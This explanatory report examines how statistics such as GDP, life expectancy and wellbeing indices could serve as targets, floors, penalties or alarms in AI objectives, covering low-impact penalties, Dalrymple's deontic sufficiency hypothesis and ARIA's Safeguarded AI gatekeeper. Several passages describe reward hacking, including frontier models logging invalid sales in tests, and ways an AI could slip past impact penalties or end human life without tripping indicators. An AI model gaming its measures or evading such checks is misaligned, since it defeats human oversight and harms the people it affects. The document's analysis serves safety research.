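# Societal indicators as proxies for human welfare in AI objectives

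## What indicators are and how an AI's objective could use them

Societal indicators are statistics that describe a whole population or economy, such as a country's economic output, monthly deaths, or self-reported life satisfaction. Governments use them to judge policy. Some proposals for making powerful artificial intelligence safe would also tie what an AI system pursues, or what it must leave alone, to these indicators. Some would have an AI raise human wellbeing as measured by surveys and statistics, while others would have it raise people's power and freedom instead. Others would have it leave a large set of indicators roughly where they would have been anyway. Other proposals keep the indicators out of the AI altogether and give them to the people who oversee it.

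### Objectives and proxies

An AI's objective, also called its utility function or reward function, is the quantity that its developers build or train it to maximize. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, describe a utility function as a rule that ranks all possible outcomes by giving each one a number. Stray (2020), in *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*, explains that to an engineer it is code that scores how good a possible output would be.

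Ideally, the number would express exactly what the designers want. Korinek and Balwit point out that the designers must first work out what that is, then convey it to the machine, which must turn it into the right actions. For example, the instruction "make us happy" doesn't specify whether happiness means moment-to-moment pleasure or general satisfaction with life, and a machine without a human's grasp of context may not interpret it sensibly.

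Designers use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for something that matters but is hard to measure. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) formalizes this. The designers' real preferences are a reward function *r\**, which is too complex for anyone to write down. The agent receives an approximation *r̂* and chooses the course of action with the highest expected *r̂*, but how good the result is for the designers depends on *r\**. Scoring outcomes is attractive because a designer could reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. Societal indicators are attractive for the same reason, since nobody needs to know how to make a country healthier in order to count its deaths.

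Researchers sometimes use a proxy simply because a program can't learn well from the true objective. A game's rewards for human players, for example, may give a learning program too little feedback, so researchers change the rewards until the program can make progress. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) observes that this replaces the true objective with a proxy. Similarly, developers of today's language models train them on scores from human annotators, other AI models or automatic checks, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) gives everyday examples of proxies: user ratings for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passing tests for working code.

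Stray reconstructs how Facebook, around the end of 2017, tried to make its News Feed do more for users' wellbeing. A ranking program cannot observe wellbeing post by post, so the company chose "meaningful social interactions" as a proxy. It asked a panel of thousands of people which content they had found meaningful, trained a model to predict such interactions, and added the predictions to the ranking. The objective did shift, and Facebook estimated that a related change to its video product helped cut time on the site by about 5 percent in one quarter. Stray found no public account of whether users' wellbeing improved.

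### Kinds of societal indicator

Gross domestic product (GDP), the best-known economic indicator, is the market value of the final goods and services a country produces in a period. National statistical offices compile it, quarterly in most rich countries.

Demographic indicators come from records of births and deaths. Excess mortality is the number of deaths above the number expected from earlier years. Statistical offices and health agencies calculate it, weekly or monthly where deaths are registered quickly. Life expectancy at birth is the number of years a newborn would live on average if the current death rates at each age never changed. National statistical offices usually publish it once a year.

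Survey-based indicators use what people report about themselves. Stray quotes the core question in many of these surveys, "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" He calls it surprisingly powerful because passing moods barely affect the answers and it works similarly across countries. National bodies such as Britain's Office for National Statistics regularly ask such questions, and the *World Happiness Report* compares countries every year on a closely related one. The report covered 156 countries at the time of *IEEE 7010* (Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues, 2020), a paper describing what was then a new engineering standard on AI and wellbeing. The paper distinguishes the objective side of wellbeing, such as health and income, from the subjective side, which only the person concerned can report.

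An index combines several indicators into one number using a fixed formula and fixed weights. The Human Development Index, for example, merges health, schooling and income per head into a score between 0 and 1. The United Nations Development Programme compiles it roughly once a year.

### Four roles for one indicator

An AI's objective can use an indicator in several ways, and the choice among them can matter more than the choice of indicator. Suppose a company asks an AI to speed up drug discovery. Let *u* be the AI's task score, the number of useful new drugs, and let the indicator *I* be national life expectancy. The baseline is the world where nobody switched the AI on, in which life expectancy would be 82 years.

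The AI can choose among four plans. It can run a small drug programme, or a large and careful one whose drugs add two years to the average life. It can run a reckless programme that tests unproven compounds on large numbers of patients and finds the most drugs, but causes many deaths. Or it can drop drugs and impose its own rules on diet, alcohol and traffic. The figures are illustrative.

| Plan | New drugs, *u* | Life expectancy, *I* | Task score minus penalty, *u* − 20 × \|*I* − 82\| | The AI picks this plan when *I* is a … |
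|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small programme | 20 | 82.1 | 18 | penalty |
| Large, careful programme | 30 | 84 | −10 | floor (at 81) |
| Reckless programme | 50 | 79 | −10 | reading |
| Rules on diet, alcohol and traffic | 0 | 86 | −80 | target |

When the indicator is the target, the AI maximises *I*. Drug discovery then matters only as a means to longer lives, and the AI abandons it as soon as something else works better. *Positive AI* (2023) argues for using wellbeing in this kind of role, as the quantity to optimise, on the grounds that it is both rich in meaning and measurable.

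With a floor, the AI keeps its task of maximising *u* but must keep *I* at or above a level *c*, here 81 years. This rules out the reckless programme, and the AI chooses the careful one for its drugs. The AI has no preference between 81 years and 86, since both meet the floor. The choice of programme therefore depends on *c*, and a floor of 78 would have allowed the reckless one. Since nobody can guarantee a future statistic, a workable floor would also need a maximum acceptable probability of a breach.

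A penalty function is a term subtracted from the objective that grows with the effect the designers want to discourage. The AI maximises *u* − *μ*|*I* − *I*₀|, where *I*₀ is the baseline value and *μ* sets how heavily a change counts. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) proposes an objective of this general shape, with "cure cancer" among its sample tasks, though its penalty covers a vast number of variables at once. In the table *μ* is 20, and at any value below about 10 the reckless programme would score highest. The function also penalises change in either direction, so the careful programme receives the same penalty for adding two years of life as it would for removing two. If designers penalised only losses, the careful programme would score highest, but the penalty would miss a sweeping change that happened to raise the indicator.

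An indicator used as a reading is not part of the objective. The AI maximises *u* and chooses the reckless programme, and people must notice the drop in life expectancy and step in. The standard that Schiff and colleagues describe takes a similar approach. Organisations choose wellbeing indicators from twelve domains, put them on a dashboard and follow them over time. Stray also relies on the people who supervise a system and remain free to change its objective. That freedom is less useful when the indicators are slow to appear. A yearly statistic could leave the dangerous trials running for months, whereas a weekly count of excess deaths might expose them much sooner.

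### Detecting disaster and measuring welfare

The canary rationale for indicators is that a number can guard against disaster without measuring all of welfare, because any large disaster would change it. The name refers to the canaries that coal miners took underground, which gas overcame before it overcame the men. Covid-19, for example, killed some 1.3 million people in the United States, and the country lost nearly 4 percent of its GDP as people cut back their activity, so the pandemic showed up in both demographic and economic indicators.

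Armstrong and Levinstein make a more general form of the argument. They want variables so broad and diverse that an AI could not gain great power without disrupting some of them. With enough variables, none needs a precise definition. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Each variable has to meet few requirements, and most of their examples have nothing to do with welfare. But they expect to need millions of variables, if not billions, to constrain a superintelligent system, so their argument does not justify confidence in a proposal that relies on GDP, mortality and a happiness survey.

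Claiming that an indicator measures welfare is much stronger than claiming that it helps detect catastrophe. A set of indicators can detect catastrophe if, in every catastrophic future, at least one of them leaves its normal range. To measure welfare, an indicator would have to rank all futures correctly, including pairs of tolerable ones. Korinek and Balwit's work helps show how much this requires. A social welfare function is a rule that combines the situations of everyone in a society into one score. One common version adds up everyone's utility with equal weight. If each person's utility also rises linearly with consumption, so that an extra dollar is worth the same to a billionaire and a beggar, the score is total consumption. Something close to GDP would measure welfare under those assumptions, but few people accept them.

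Much of the familiar criticism of GDP therefore does not undermine the canary rationale. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) calls GDP an incomplete representation of human welfare and warns that AI scales up whatever objective it is given, so small errors in the objective can become large distortions. This is a serious objection to using GDP as a target, but a weaker one to using it as one alarm among several, because its incompleteness does no harm if another indicator covers what GDP misses.

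Indicators used as an alarm can fail by not moving during a disaster (a missed alarm) or by moving when there is no disaster (a false alarm). For example, the careful drug programme set off a false alarm under the penalty by adding two years of life. Using indicators as a target requires the stronger claim, because the AI acts on every small difference in the number. The other three roles need only detection, provided that both kinds of error stay rare.

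### Goodhart's law and the points of dispute

All this assumes that the indicator will still measure what it did before an AI began to pursue it. Goodhart's law suggests it may not, because a measure tends to lose its link to what it measured once somebody pursues it as a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart proposed the law in 1975, after monetary measures had broken down when central banks adopted them as targets. The usual wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020), which recounts this history, adds that in deep learning the measure is the target by definition. The law began as an adage, and mathematical work on it is recent. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies how the damage depends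 on the statistical relation between the measure and the goal.

In AI, the typical result is called specification gaming or reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend. It is common in recent systems. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight test settings. In one, a sales job, the valid sales fall short of the quota, and a model can reach it only by logging an invalid sale. Every frontier model they tested gamed the task at least some of the time in most of the settings. These are small office and coding tasks, some of them deliberately artificial, and a sales log is easier to falsify than a national death count. The results show that current models will exploit a faulty measure when one is within reach, but not whether a future system could do the same to a statistic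 based on millions of separate records.

Positions on indicators differ over four questions. Would a catastrophe change the indicators early enough for people, or the AI's own objective, to respond? Would the indicators stay accurate once a capable system had reason to raise them or hold them steady? Can a few averages represent a society whose members fare differently and disagree about what is good for them? And would a floor or a penalty be so rigid that it blocks changes people would welcome, such as a drug that adds two years to the average life?

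## Indicators as an alarm for large-scale harm

People who disagree about what makes a life good mostly agree that famine, war and plague are bad. The canary rationale relies on that agreement and leaves open what welfare is and how to settle trade-offs within it. Mortality tables don't measure friendship, for example, but a disaster that destroyed friendship everywhere would almost certainly also kill people or stop them from working.

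Adding an indicator can only improve the chance of detecting a disaster, since the disaster would go undetected only if that indicator also stayed flat. Suppose that each of ten indicators has a 30 percent chance of staying flat during a disaster. If those chances are independent, all ten stay flat about six times in a million. Real indicators are not independent, because a disaster that leaves output unchanged will probably leave employment and trade unchanged too. For this purpose, variety therefore matters more than number. Deaths, electricity use and crop yields together cover more kinds of disaster than ten measures of the economy.

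More indicators also produce more false alarms. Suppose an indicator leaves its normal range one year in a hundred for ordinary reasons. With 100 such independent indicators, at least one would do so in 63 percent of years. Recessions and epidemics can happen without an AI causing them, so designers need a comparison that separates the AI's effects from everything else.

### The world without the AI

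Armstrong and Levinstein start with how simple goals go wrong in a powerful system. An AI with the goal of curing one woman's cancer could achieve it by killing her and every cell in her body, and a spam filter could stop spam by shutting down the internet. The usual remedy is a list of prohibitions, such as not killing or imprisoning anyone and not reducing happiness or perceived liberty, but the list has to grow as the AI becomes more powerful. Armstrong and Levinstein propose limiting how much the AI changes the world, without first sorting the changes into good and bad.

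Their objective is

*U* = *u* − *μR*

where *u* and *μ* are the task score and the penalty's weight, as in the drug example, and *R* measures impact in general. They put an upper limit on *u* and choose the task so that the AI can get close to the limit without much difficulty. An AI that gained something from every extra paperclip, without limit, could always find a number of paperclips large enough to outweigh the penalty. With a cap on *u*, further paperclips soon add nothing.

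As before, the baseline is the world in which nobody switched the AI on. Armstrong and Levinstein give that world a definite probability by imagining that the activation signal travels along a wire through a noisy environment, such as an unstable gas, that might block it. *X* is the event that the signal arrives, and ¬*X* is the event that it does not. The designers can make the chance of a blockage as small as they like, so they can be almost certain of getting a working AI.

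This baseline has two problems. If the signal failed, people would probably try again, so the world meant to lack the AI would soon contain it. The news that the AI was running could also be enough to change the world. Armstrong and Levinstein refer to separate techniques for the first problem. For the second, they suggest sealing the AI in a box so that outsiders cannot see whether it is on.

The comparison also has to ignore trivial differences. Any action moves atoms, and small differences grow in chaotic systems such as the weather. In one of Armstrong and Levinstein's examples, the AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. They don't want to count this as high impact, since many minor events could have swung such an election. They therefore compare what one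 could predict in advance in each world rather than what later happens.

### Billions of variables

To compare the two worlds, Armstrong and Levinstein describe each by a long list of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, the night-time brightness of the South Pole, and the speed at which Jupiter's moon Io rotates. Worlds with the same values on every variable fall into the same cell and count as identical. The number of cells grows very fast as variables are added, and thirty yes/no variables produce more than a billion.

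The penalty is the largest change in the probability of any one cell:

*R* = max |*P*(*V*|*X*) − *P*(*V*|¬*X*)|

Here *V* is a list of values, one for each variable. For each possible list, the AI calculates the probability of those values if it runs and if it does not. *R* is the largest difference between the two probabilities across all lists.

The variables can be defined loosely because they only have to sort possible worlds into cells. For example, designers could define the Shanghai closing numbers as whatever signal comes down a particular wire, even though the wire would carry silence or noise in a world without a stock exchange. This is an advantage over using an indicator as a target, where a mistake in the definition of output or health becomes a mistake in the goal. Nobody has to measure the variables either, because the AI only needs its best estimate of *R*.

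A variable that depends too directly on whether the AI is on would trigger the penalty immediately. The AI's own electricity consumption is therefore unsuitable, but the surrounding county's consumption would work if the AI's share is too small to detect within normal variation.

Armstrong and Levinstein intend the penalty to apply before the AI takes control of anything important. An AI that already ruled the world could set the variables to any values it liked, so the scheme depends on the disruption the AI would cause while gaining that control.

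To see how the objective ranks plans, suppose the only variable is whether life expectancy is above 70, which has probability 0.98 without the AI. Plan A scores 0.6 on the task and lowers this probability to 0.97. Plan B scores the maximum of 1 and lowers it to 0.02. Let *μ* be 10.

There are two cells, "above 70" and "not above 70", so a fall in the probability of one raises the probability of the other by the same amount. Plan A therefore has *R* = 0.01 and a total score of 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Plan B has *R* = 0.96 and a total score of 1 − 9.6 = −8.6, so the AI chooses plan A.

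The cap on *u* matters because the penalty is also limited. Armstrong and Levinstein describe the penalty as unlimited, but this version of *R* is a difference between two probabilities and cannot exceed 1, so with *μ* at 10 the penalty cannot exceed 10. If plan B could achieve a task score of 100, it would easily win. Because *u* cannot exceed 1, any plan with *R* above 0.1 scores below zero, the AI's score for doing nothing. The protection depends on *μ* being large compared with the cap, and choosing *μ* is a problem in itself.

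### A weakness in the formula

The penalty works with one variable but can almost disappear with many. The calculations that follow are not in Armstrong and Levinstein's paper.

We can add 40 yes/no variables that behave like fair coin tosses, independent of one another and of human survival. Air pressure in Dhaka would roughly provide these, if each variable recorded whether the pressure was above its median on one of 40 widely spaced days. Plan C achieves a task score of 1 and is certain to end human life, but it does not affect these 40 variables.

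The 41 variables make about 2.2 trillion cells. Without the AI, each cell that combines a life expectancy above 70 with one particular pattern of the other 40 variables has a probability of 0.98 × 2⁻⁴⁰, which is less than one in a trillion. Plan C reduces that probability to zero, and each cell with a life expectancy of 70 or less gains the same amount. The largest difference in any cell is therefore 0.98 × 2⁻⁴⁰, and multiplying it by 10 gives a penalty of about nine trillionths. Plan C scores almost exactly 1, which is higher than plan A's score.

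| Plan | Task score, *u* | Chance of life expectancy above 70 | Total score with 1 variable | Total score with 41 variables, largest difference | Total score with 41 variables, total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.97 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 0.02 | −8.6 | 1.0 | −8.6 |
| C (ends human life) | 1 | 0 | −8.8 | 1.0 | −8.8 |

This holds generally, because the difference between two probabilities cannot be greater than the larger of them. *R* therefore cannot be greater than the probability of the most likely cell in either world. If every complete description of the world is improbable, both with the AI and without it, *R* is close to zero whatever happens to the people. Under this formula, adding unpredictable variables makes it easier for the AI to find a harmful plan that escapes the penalty, although Armstrong and Levinstein expect each added variable to make it harder.

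A larger *μ* would not solve the problem. An AI could leave people alone but fix the 40 variables in one known pattern. The probability of that pattern combined with a life expectancy above 70 would rise from almost zero to 0.98, so *R* would be about 0.98. At any value of *μ*, the penalty for fixing 40 unimportant variables would be about a trillion times the penalty for killing everyone.

Armstrong and Levinstein write that "softer" versions of the maximum could work as well, which leaves room for a repair. One candidate is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences over all the cells. For plan C it is 0.98, which gives a total score of −8.8. (If human survival without the AI were certain, the largest single difference would be exactly 2⁻⁴⁰ and the total variation exactly 1.) Adding a variable can never reduce total variation, because splitting a cell in two cannot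 shrink the total difference inside it. This fits the canary rationale that more indicators should make a disaster harder to miss.

Total variation has the opposite fault. If an AI shifts the probability of each of a million independent yes/no variables from 50 percent to 50.1 percent, the distance is about 0.68. With a billion variables it is practically 1, so the AI would receive a slightly larger penalty for a billion imperceptible changes than for ending human life in plan C. Armstrong and Levinstein note that the problem would be less severe where the AI cannot predict an effect, because its two probabilities stay close together. This helps less as the AI gets better at prediction.

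Designers could also compare the variables one at a time and take the largest change in any of them. This gives 0.98 for plan C and 0.001 for the billion nudges. It is also closest to the canary rationale, which requires only that some indicator will move. However, it misses changes in how the variables combine. For example, an AI could leave the yearly numbers of power cuts and cold spells unchanged but make all the cuts happen during cold spells.

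### Other ways to measure impact

Armstrong and Levinstein also propose alternatives that do not count cells. One uses a large collection of utility functions, chosen to include approximations of everything people may care about. The penalty is the largest difference, across these functions, between the expected value with the AI on and with it off. Human extinction would change many of these values a great deal, however many coin tosses the world contained. The drawback is that somebody has to assemble the collection. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that the AI itself or another superintelligent system could do so, but this would require some of the trust that the variables were supposed to make unnecessary.

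Another alternative defines low impact as being hard to detect. If no record remains of a nineteenth-century Londoner, that person probably had little effect on the present. An ideal observer could look at random samples of data from, say, 50 years after the activation date, and the AI's impact would be measured by how much data the observer needs to tell whether it had been on. An AI that had reorganised the world would leave traces in almost any sample.

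All the versions share two weaknesses that Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge. The AI calculates the penalty from its own forecasts, so changing how it forecasts could change the penalty. Also, many AIs that each have a low impact could have a large impact together. If 50 AIs each carried out plan A and the effects added up, the chance of a life expectancy above 70 would fall from 0.98 to 0.48. Each AI compares the world with one in which only that AI is missing, so each would be penalized for only one percentage point.

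The authors propose making each AI indifferent to the existence of the others, but they call this a patch. They warn that people stop patching an idea when they run out of objections, which doesn't mean the idea is safe.

### The deontic sufficiency hypothesis

One way to avoid missing anything important is to use billions of arbitrary variables. Another is to find a few variables that are reliable enough. In December 2022 the software engineer David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, conjectured that such a small set exists. He called this the deontic sufficiency hypothesis, after the branch of ethics concerned with duties and prohibitions.

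The hypothesis assumes a detailed mathematical model of the world, in which a computer can check an AI's plan before anyone carries it out. It states that some set of features that people can understand will score any finite course of events in the model. Each score is zero at best and negative otherwise. If all the scores are near zero, people can be reasonably confident of existential safety, meaning that humanity avoids extinction or comparable ruin. The hypothesis also states that it is feasible, with high probability, to keep the scores at zero using technology that science can reach. Without this condition the hypothesis would be trivial, because a rule against all change might be safe, but no useful plan could satisfy it.

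The canary rationale is that any catastrophe would move at least one feature away from zero. Leaving probabilities aside, this is logically the same as saying that if all features are near zero, we are safe. Dalrymple's analogy is that a person who knows nothing about music can still be confident that their ears are safe if the sound stays below 80 decibels. He wants the features to prevent disaster for a limited period, while researchers work on the harder problem of giving AI good goals. He does not claim that the features capture human values.

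His leading candidates for the features are boundaries, which Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant had begun to formalise. A boundary separates a living thing or a group from its surroundings, as skin separates a body from the air. One mathematical version is the Markov blanket, a set of variables between an inside and an outside. Anyone who knows the values of these variables learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside. Violence and infection cross a person's boundary, so they would make the corresponding feature negative.

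GDP is a total and life expectancy an average, so gains for some people can hide losses for others. In August 2022 Dalrymple described a "night-watchman" AI that would score how well each citizen's boundaries and basic access to natural resources were protected, and take the lowest score as its utility. If somebody killed one citizen in a country of ten million, life expectancy would barely change, but the lowest score would fall sharply.

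The features also depend on what causes a harm. Cancer lowers life expectancy but develops inside a person's boundary, so on Dalrymple's account a boundary-protecting AI would probably not prevent deaths from cancer, although it could prevent deaths from violence or pandemics. A recession lowers GDP without crossing anyone's boundary. Zero is the best possible score, so the AI has no reason to push a feature beyond it, whereas GDP has no natural maximum.

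Statistical offices publish GDP after the events it measures, when people may still be able to respond. Dalrymple's features would instead apply to predicted events, so a computer could reject a plan before it did any harm. This check would be only as good as the model making the predictions. Dalrymple once doubted that a formal model could prove anything about real effects, because a model is not the world it describes, but he came to think that sufficiently good models are plausible.

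### Can a finite list be enough?

One critic in the online discussion of the plan argued that no finite list of rules could ensure existential safety, and that following such a list could even lead to a dystopia. His best example is an AI that runs the entire economy, waits until people have forgotten how to manage without it, and then stops maintaining the systems that keep them alive. Everyone dies without the AI crossing anyone's boundary. He also pointed out that crossing a boundary can be right, as when a surgeon operates.

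A defender of boundaries replied that the operation violates no boundary because the patient has consented to it. The defender also argued that abandoning the economy is a kind of theft and does cross a boundary, because people made plans relying on the AI's promise to support them, and breaking that promise takes something from them. Other cases were harder, such as the critic's example of killing Hitler in 1940. The defender wondered whether the theory would have to minimise violations overall, but disliked how close that came to utilitarianism.

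The reply about promises works only by extending the concept of a boundary to a case it did not cover. Armstrong and Levinstein distrust this kind of patching, and the next case may not be as easy to cover.

But the objection is stronger against a list of forbidden acts than against a list of bad outcomes. There may be endless ways to kill everyone, and a list of acts would have to anticipate them all, whereas a feature measuring deaths would detect the result whether the cause was poison or neglect. Dalrymple's plan included conditions on outcomes, such as everyone having enough resources for at least their previous standard of living, which would fail as soon as the abandoned economy stopped delivering food.

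The features score finite courses of events, so they would miss an AI that kept the economy running until just after the scored period ended and then caused harm. How far the checks extend into the future therefore matters more than whether the list of features is finite. Ordinary statistics have the same difficulty with disasters that unfold without moving any indicator.

### From hypothesis to research programme

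*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) proposes a "gatekeeper" that would let an autonomous AI operate only if it came with a proof of safety. Dalrymple developed the approach at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds high-risk research. People and AI systems would together write a mathematical model of the setting and a specification of what must not happen there. Another AI would search for a proof that the autonomous system meets the specification, and a simple, trusted program would check the proof. The guarantee would cover every plausible starting condition, whereas ordinary tests cover only the situations testers try.

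One of his sample specifications turns the idea of harm relative to a baseline into a formula. In words, it requires that

*P*(the AI's actions harm someone who would have come to no harm if the AI had done nothing) < 10⁻⁴

Like Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty, this constraint compares a world shaped by the AI with one that isn't, but it is stricter about harm and more lenient about other changes. Plan A, which the penalty allowed, lowers the chance of a life expectancy above 70 by one percentage point. If a fall to 70 or below harms at least one person, the probability of harm is at least 0.01, or 100 times the limit. A plan that added two years to everyone's life without hurting anyone would pass, however many indicators it changed.

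The specification, however, loses much of the canary rationale's appeal, because somebody has to define "harm". It also applies the same limit to a plan that might injure one person as to one that might kill everyone. Dalrymple saw a substantial risk that such specifications would not reflect the views of everyone they affect, and planned a process in which different groups would deliberate over acceptable risks. He proposed starting with demonstrations on systems narrower than society as a whole, such as electricity grids, supply chains and clinical trials.

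The programme changed course before it reached even these at full scale. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that AI companies' general models had improved faster than he expected. He now thought they would soon have many of the skills the gatekeeper needed, which weakened the case for funding a dedicated team to train specialised models, and ARIA stopped selecting that team. It later also dropped a planned round of applications in physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme's hope that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available had proved wrong.

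After almost three years, Dalrymple then handed the programme to Nora Ammann and became a technical adviser (ARIA, 2026). In the conversation *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, he was tempted to return to an early view he had retracted, that AI was not a worry because minds naturally tend towards certain values. If that view were right, an alarm against catastrophe would be less necessary, but it is a conjecture about minds that has not been established for any existing system.

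In the revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann judges that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme moved £18 million from training models to building tools for mathematical proof, and made cybersecurity its first application. The theoretical part keeps the idea of a baseline, so a specification may still limit the probability of a harmful outcome relative to a world in which the system does nothing. Ammann observes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them. Better proof tools therefore don't settle the main question for the deontic sufficiency hypothesis, because a proof can show that a plan keeps every feature near zero but not that the features are the right ones.

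ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. Proving that software is secure does not require defining harm to a society, so these projects will not test whether a short list of features can rule out catastrophe.

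## A wellbeing index as the thing to maximise

Some proposals would have an AI maximise an index of wellbeing. This requires a better index than one used only to warn of problems. Most proponents accept that the index will be imperfect, but argue that AI systems already affect whole societies by maximising revenue, clicks or efficiency, and that measures of wellbeing would be better targets.

In Stray's examples, a scheduling system that maximises efficiency may give workers erratic hours, and a pricing system that maximises profit may charge poorer people more. He argues that optimisation on this scale is already happening and that companies won't improve its effects by declining to measure them, but he doesn't go as far as saying that AI should optimise wellbeing. *Optimising for Flourishing* applies similar reasoning to future AI. If machines make most goods cheap and plentiful, higher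 output will do less to improve people's lives, so it becomes a poor goal for an AI.

The argument that a wellbeing index is a better target than clicks is persuasive for a news feed, whose operators can watch the results and change the metric. It is less reassuring for a powerful system that people cannot easily correct, because such a system would have no reason to protect anything the index left out, however much better the index was than clicks.

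### Wellbeing in recommender systems

A recommender system chooses which posts, videos or products each user sees. Stray suggests a procedure for using wellbeing to steer such a system. The company first picks a wellbeing measure, preferably an established one. The people affected should have the most say at this step. The company then defines a proxy that it can collect from those people and estimate for each possible recommendation. It judges the product team by this proxy, and the team may add the proxy to the ranking program's objective or change the product in some other way. The company keeps checking whether the measure still suits the circumstances. Facebook roughly followed this procedure with "meaningful social interactions", but it did not consult users when choosing the measure.

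The same approach could cover people who never use the product. For example, a ride-sharing company could count the traffic jams its cars cause for everyone else. A platform for casual work could measure how much each worker's income varies from week to week, and assign jobs to make that income steadier.

A company might expect to lose money this way. However, Stray reports that when YouTube began to suppress clickbait, people watched less at first, but viewing recovered within a few months. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* describes an experiment comparing a recommender that predicts what people actually want with one that predicts what they would ideally want. People were more likely to choose the first kind of recommendation and enjoyed it more, but they felt better off with the second kind and were more willing to pay for the service and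 use it again. This is good evidence that clicks are a poor measure of what is good for users. But the results concern individuals' opinions of a service, and it is much harder to connect a ranking program to a community's wellbeing.

*Positive AI* treats a platform, its users and their surroundings as one feedback loop, in which the system acts, measures the effect on wellbeing and adjusts. For the loop to work, someone must be able to trace a change in wellbeing to a feature of the platform. This is hard because the platform observes only a small part of a user's life. If a teenager starts eating differently, the cause may be the pictures on Instagram, but it may also be a breakup or a new fitness programme.

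Life satisfaction changes little from week to week, whereas a ranking program adjusts constantly. If a company updated its program daily and surveyed its users every three months, it would make about ninety updates between surveys and couldn't tell which of them had mattered. A program that needs quick feedback will therefore tend to optimise momentary pleasure, such as watching one more episode late at night, which the viewer regrets the next morning. *Positive AI* suggests using interviews and other qualitative feedback to supplement slow survey data, but acknowledges that there is no agreed method for turning them into metrics for a large system. It proposes wellbeing as the overall aim but warns against reducing it to a single number.

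Other researchers come closer to proposing a single number. *Challenging social media threats using collective well-being-aware recommendation algorithms* describes a recommender that would maximise a measure of collective wellbeing, summed over the long term. The measure would cover addiction, disinformation and polarisation together, since fixing one alone could make another worse. *A framework for designing AI systems that support community wellbeing* puts more weight on who designs the system, and its methods have the community lead the design. Its case study comes from the researchers' own university during the Covid-19 pandemic.

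Community involvement matters partly because expressing a political choice as a number can make it look technical. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* raises this concern and describes a way to involve people without asking them to write formulas. Researchers show participants two posts that differ in, say, how informative they are, and ask which should rank higher. Many answers combined show what the community wants the metric to reward.

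### The flourishing index

Keyun Ruan and Jonathan Teubner of Harvard University and John Bremen of the consulting firm WTW published *Optimising for Flourishing* in August 2026. They define flourishing as a condition in which all aspects of a person's life are good, including their surroundings. Each of the six dimensions in their index combines survey answers with records that organisations and governments already keep, because surveys alone are too slow and expensive to follow fast changes in AI.

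The paper writes the index as a weighted sum,

*F* = *ω*₁*PW* + *ω*₂*EW* + *ω*₃*FW* + *ω*₄*RW* + *ω*₅*SW* + *ω*₆*PLW*

where the six terms are physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing, and the weights *ω* add up to 1. Return on flourishing (RoF) is the change in the index divided by the resources spent:

*RoF* = Δ*F* / *C*

The paper's example is a company that introduces AI into about 2,000 customer-service and office jobs. Output rises by 15 percent and errors fall by 12 percent, but workers lose autonomy, financial security, contact with their teams and a sense of meaning. This report adds the scores below to that example, using a scale from 0 to 10 and equal weights.

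| Dimension | Sample indicators | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Self-rated health, preventable deaths | 6.0 | 7.2 |
| Emotional | Life satisfaction, suicide rate | 6.0 | 6.6 |
| Financial | Worry about expenses, emergency savings | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| Relational | Loneliness, volunteering | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| Spiritual | Sense of meaning, hope | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| Planetary | Emissions, biodiversity | 6.0 | 6.0 |
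| **Index, *F*** | | **6.0** | **6.1** |

If the project costs £2 million, its return is 0.1 / 2 = 0.05 points per million pounds. The return is positive because the gains from less physical strain and stress outweigh the losses elsewhere. Under the paper's criteria, a positive return is not enough for approval. No important dimension may fall below an agreed minimum, and no affected group may suffer an unacceptable loss. If the minimum were 5.5, relational wellbeing would fall below it and the company would have to redesign the project, perhaps by guaranteeing jobs or keeping teams together. The result must also hold under other reasonable weights, and the project must do at least as well as the feasible alternatives.

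The formula compares the index before and after the AI is introduced, which would mislead if wellbeing fell everywhere that year for an unrelated reason. The paper therefore proposes introducing the AI in stages over twelve months and comparing the first departments with those still waiting. Individual indicators can also be hard to interpret, since a rise in sick leave can mean that workers are less healthy or that they now find it easier to take time off.

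A ratio is useful for ranking investments but would be a strange objective. Suppose a £20,000 quiet room raises the index by 0.002 points. Its return is 0.1 points per million pounds, twice that of the AI project, although it does almost nothing for anyone. An AI that maximised RoF could score highest by finding one tiny, cheap improvement and stopping there.

For AI systems, the paper offers a different formula:

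*R* = *αΠ* + *βF*

Here *Π* is profit, engagement or output, and *α* and *β* set how much each part counts. As AI makes goods abundant, *β* moves towards 1 and flourishing becomes the main goal. The formula does not contain the minimums, so a large enough profit can make up for a fall in *F*, and within *F* better health can make up for loneliness. In the terms of the drug example, the formula uses the index as a target, while the approval rules add a floor for each dimension. An AI given only the formula would have no reason to respect the floors.

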